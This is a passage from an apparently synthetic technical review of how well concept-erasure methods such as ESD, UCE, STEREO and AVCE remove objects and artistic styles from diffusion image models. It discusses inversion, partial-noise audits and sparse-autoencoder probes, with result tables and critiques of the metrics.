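With noise from the erased model and no prompt, the reproduction rate fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. In the sample pictures, background or something else replaces the object, and the surroundings stay largely intact. Weng and colleagues don't report an image quality score for the whole test.

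The remedy also tests the model's knowledge better than the inversion itself does. Where the object disappeared, its earlier return had depended on what the starting noise carried in the replaced region. Where it came back, the erased model had redrawn it from the surroundings or from fragments of the object outside that region. Horses returned in 46.0% of UCE's pictures, although the program had replaced the area where it located the horse. Comparing these pictures with ones in which the replaced region covers the whole horse would show how much the fragments contribute.

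Cars were the hardest to remove. After UCE, they still appeared in 82.0% of pictures, compared with 26.7% for trucks. Streets and parking spaces may suggest a car even when none is visible, or the program may have located cars less completely.

IRECE does not remove anything from the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers could apply it to every request, but anyone with a copy of the model could run the model without IRECE.

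### Scoring pictures restored from partial noise

Inversion searches for starting noise that the model will turn into the picture. A partial-diffusion audit instead adds random noise to a picture of the erased concept, stops while some of the picture remains, and has the erased model remove the noise without a prompt. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, introduced two scores for such outputs and concluded that current methods often conceal a concept instead of removing it.

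Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, used both scores, with 50 pictures per concept:

- The concept confidence score is a classifier's confidence that the output still belongs to the erased concept. A low value indicates forgetting.
- The concept retrieval score, as they define it, is the CLIP cosine similarity between the output and the picture before noise was added. They count a high value as forgetting.

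The definition of the retrieval score contradicts its interpretation. A perfect copy of the original picture would have a similarity of 1, but Deng and colleagues interpret 1 as complete forgetting. Their published numbers seem to use a reversed scale, perhaps because a program subtracted the similarity from 1. Methods with high confidence scores have low retrieval scores, whereas the two should rise together if both measure how much of a concept returns. The name "retrieval score" suggests the opposite, that a high value means more retrieval. The confidence score is therefore safer to use.

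The table gives results for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, after erasing ten ImageNet classes at once. AVCE is the paper's method, and AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, is built to resist adversarial prompts.

| Model | Object found, plain prompts | Confidence score | Retrieval score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 87.2% | – | – |
| ESD | 77.8% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| MACE | 64.3% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
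| AdvUnlearn | 69.3% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| STEREO | 72.2% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Deng and colleagues present the audit as evidence that models retain knowledge of a concept even after erasure appears to succeed. On SDXL, however, the older methods had mostly failed already. One model still drew the object in 72.2% of pictures when prompted for it, so its knowledge was not hidden. By contrast, when Lu and colleagues erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model erased with STEREO never produced the object from a plain prompt. Deng and colleagues' golf ball example on Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports their argument better than the table does, because methods that block hostile prompts still score badly in the audit.

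The audit is also fairly easy for a model to fail. The added noise stops at 60% of the schedule, where the clean picture still has about 40% of its strength. In diffusion completion, the picture had at most about 20% of its strength left when the erased model took over. A denoiser never trained on golf balls might restore a round, white, dimpled object because its outline and shading are still there.

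Deng and colleagues averaged the scores over six guidance weights, from 1 to 10, to make them more robust. But the prompt in this audit is empty, so ordinary classifier-free guidance has no difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions to amplify, and the six settings should give nearly the same result.

The missing values for the original SDXL matter more. If the original's confidence score were 0.87, ESD's 0.85 would mean almost no forgetting, but if it were 0.99, ESD would have had a noticeable effect. A model trained without images of golf balls would show what score to expect from complete forgetting.

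### Training a model to pass the audit

AVCE searches for text embeddings that still bring a concept back and edits the cross-attention layers so that they respond to the concept much as they would to an empty prompt. It also edits the self-attention layers, which receive no text and relate regions of the picture to each other. It weakens these layers in the directions that are most active where the object appears. Further training then reduces what the edits missed.

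On SDXL, AVCE lowered the success rate of three kinds of adversarial prompt to between 14.5% and 17.2%, compared with 68.2% to 80.4% for STEREO. Its pictures for ordinary captions had an FID of 14.9, against 11.9 for the original model and 13.9 for ESD. For five artistic styles, AVCE had a confidence score of 0.15, while the older methods scored between 0.60 and 0.83. The ten-object results were weaker on Flux 1.0, a newer model, but AVCE's confidence score was still 0.29, compared with at least 0.63 for the other methods.

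Passing an audit is weaker evidence when the developer designed the method around it. Training can close the route that the audit examines while leaving others open, much as training against hostile prompts left Receler exposed to inverted pictures. Deng and colleagues chose AVCE's method with this audit in mind, and the training and the audit target the same visual layers. The result is not circular, however, because the training compares noise estimates with and without the concept's embedding, whereas the audit uses partly noised pictures and no prompt.

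AVCE's low confidence score could also come from general damage to the model's ability to restore pictures. The method changes how self-attention processes every picture, and the FID covers only pictures made from prompts. An experimenter could test this by adding the same amount of noise to pictures of objects that AVCE should have kept, then having the model restore them. If the model restores dogs but not golf balls, the loss is specific to the erased concept.

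Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single audit and that other probes may find traces it misses. They did not test whether a short round of fine-tuning brings the concepts back, or try attacks designed with knowledge of their method. An independent group could provide stronger evidence by applying inversion, diffusion completion and fine-tuning to the finished model, because AVCE was not built around those tests.

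### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the activity inside a larger model as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers train it to reproduce the original activity from those few features, hoping that each feature will stand for something recognisable, such as fur or wheels. They can then measure how an erasure changed each feature, or strengthen a feature and see what the model draws.

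Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, trained sparse autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied them to models from six erasure methods. They compared prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and found the features whose response to the target had weakened. During generation, they added the original model's average response on 30 of these features to the erased model's activity. The generation prompts came from a type of scene they had not used to choose the features.

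The main control used the same values on 30 other random features to test whether any disturbance of that kind would make the object appear. The table shows how often a detector found the target for three of the methods. The last column gives the highest rate for the random features in the same three models.

| Target | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 0% |
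| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% | 62% | 8% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% | 92% | 4% |
| Van Gogh | 12% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Monet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 94% | 55% | 78% | 0% |
| Kirchner | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if its rate was at least 20 percentage points above the random control and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Across all six methods, they recovered objects in 21 of 23 combinations of concept and method, but styles in only 5 of 19, all of them Seurat.

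These rates are probably too high. Each is the better of two runs that used different layers, and Shi and colleagues reused some test scenes while developing the procedure, so they call this part exploratory. They then held the procedure fixed and generated new pictures of cats with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), and in none when they used random features. The effect remains but is far below 76% and misses their threshold for recovery. In a test on the newer FLUX.1-schnell model, the detector found spaniels in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

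Detectors also count fragments of an object as the object. Some outputs had cat fur but no cat, and in several bicycle pictures repeated frames replaced the person the prompt asked for. Three people rated a sample of the cat pictures and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. This confirms that whole cats can return, though only for one concept and one method.

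The controls with random features rule out a general disturbance as the explanation, and directions taken from another concept rarely worked. But neither control rules out that the experimenter supplied the missing knowledge, because the added values come from the original model, and Shi and colleagues found that they can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The erased model must still be able to turn the added activity into a cat, but we don't know how much knowledge of cats its weights already held.

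The poor results for styles depend on the choice of probe. When Shi and colleagues added the full average difference between target and comparison prompts, without selecting features, the mean rate for styles rose from 24% to 37%, and the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner reappeared. A few features may describe a style poorly.

### Agreement and conflict with tests on finished pictures

The results are most consistent across tests for UCE. The erased model rarely draws the object when prompted, but it can finish one that the original model started, it regenerates the object from the original model's noise, and it responds to features of the object added inside the network. Each test supplies different information, so it is less plausible that the supplied information alone explains every result. ESD-u tends to resist recovery of the object better than ESD-x, both in diffusion completion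 and in the feature tests on cats and fire hydrants.

The tests give conflicting results on how much the methods differ. Diffusion completion clearly separated UCE from gradient ascent, but PSNR is nearly the same for every erased model as for the original. The results for Van Gogh's style also conflict. Erased models reproduce his paintings almost as well as the original model does, yet adding selected features seldom brings the style back. Reproducing a painting is a different ability from applying its style to a new scene, and erasure normally aims to remove only the second.

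Part of the conflict may come from which erasure methods were tested. Neither the inversion experiments nor the feature tests included gradient ascent or the task-vector method, which left the model least able to finish an object that the original model had started. Running inversion on those models would show whether a model must be able to draw a church to reach a high PSNR.
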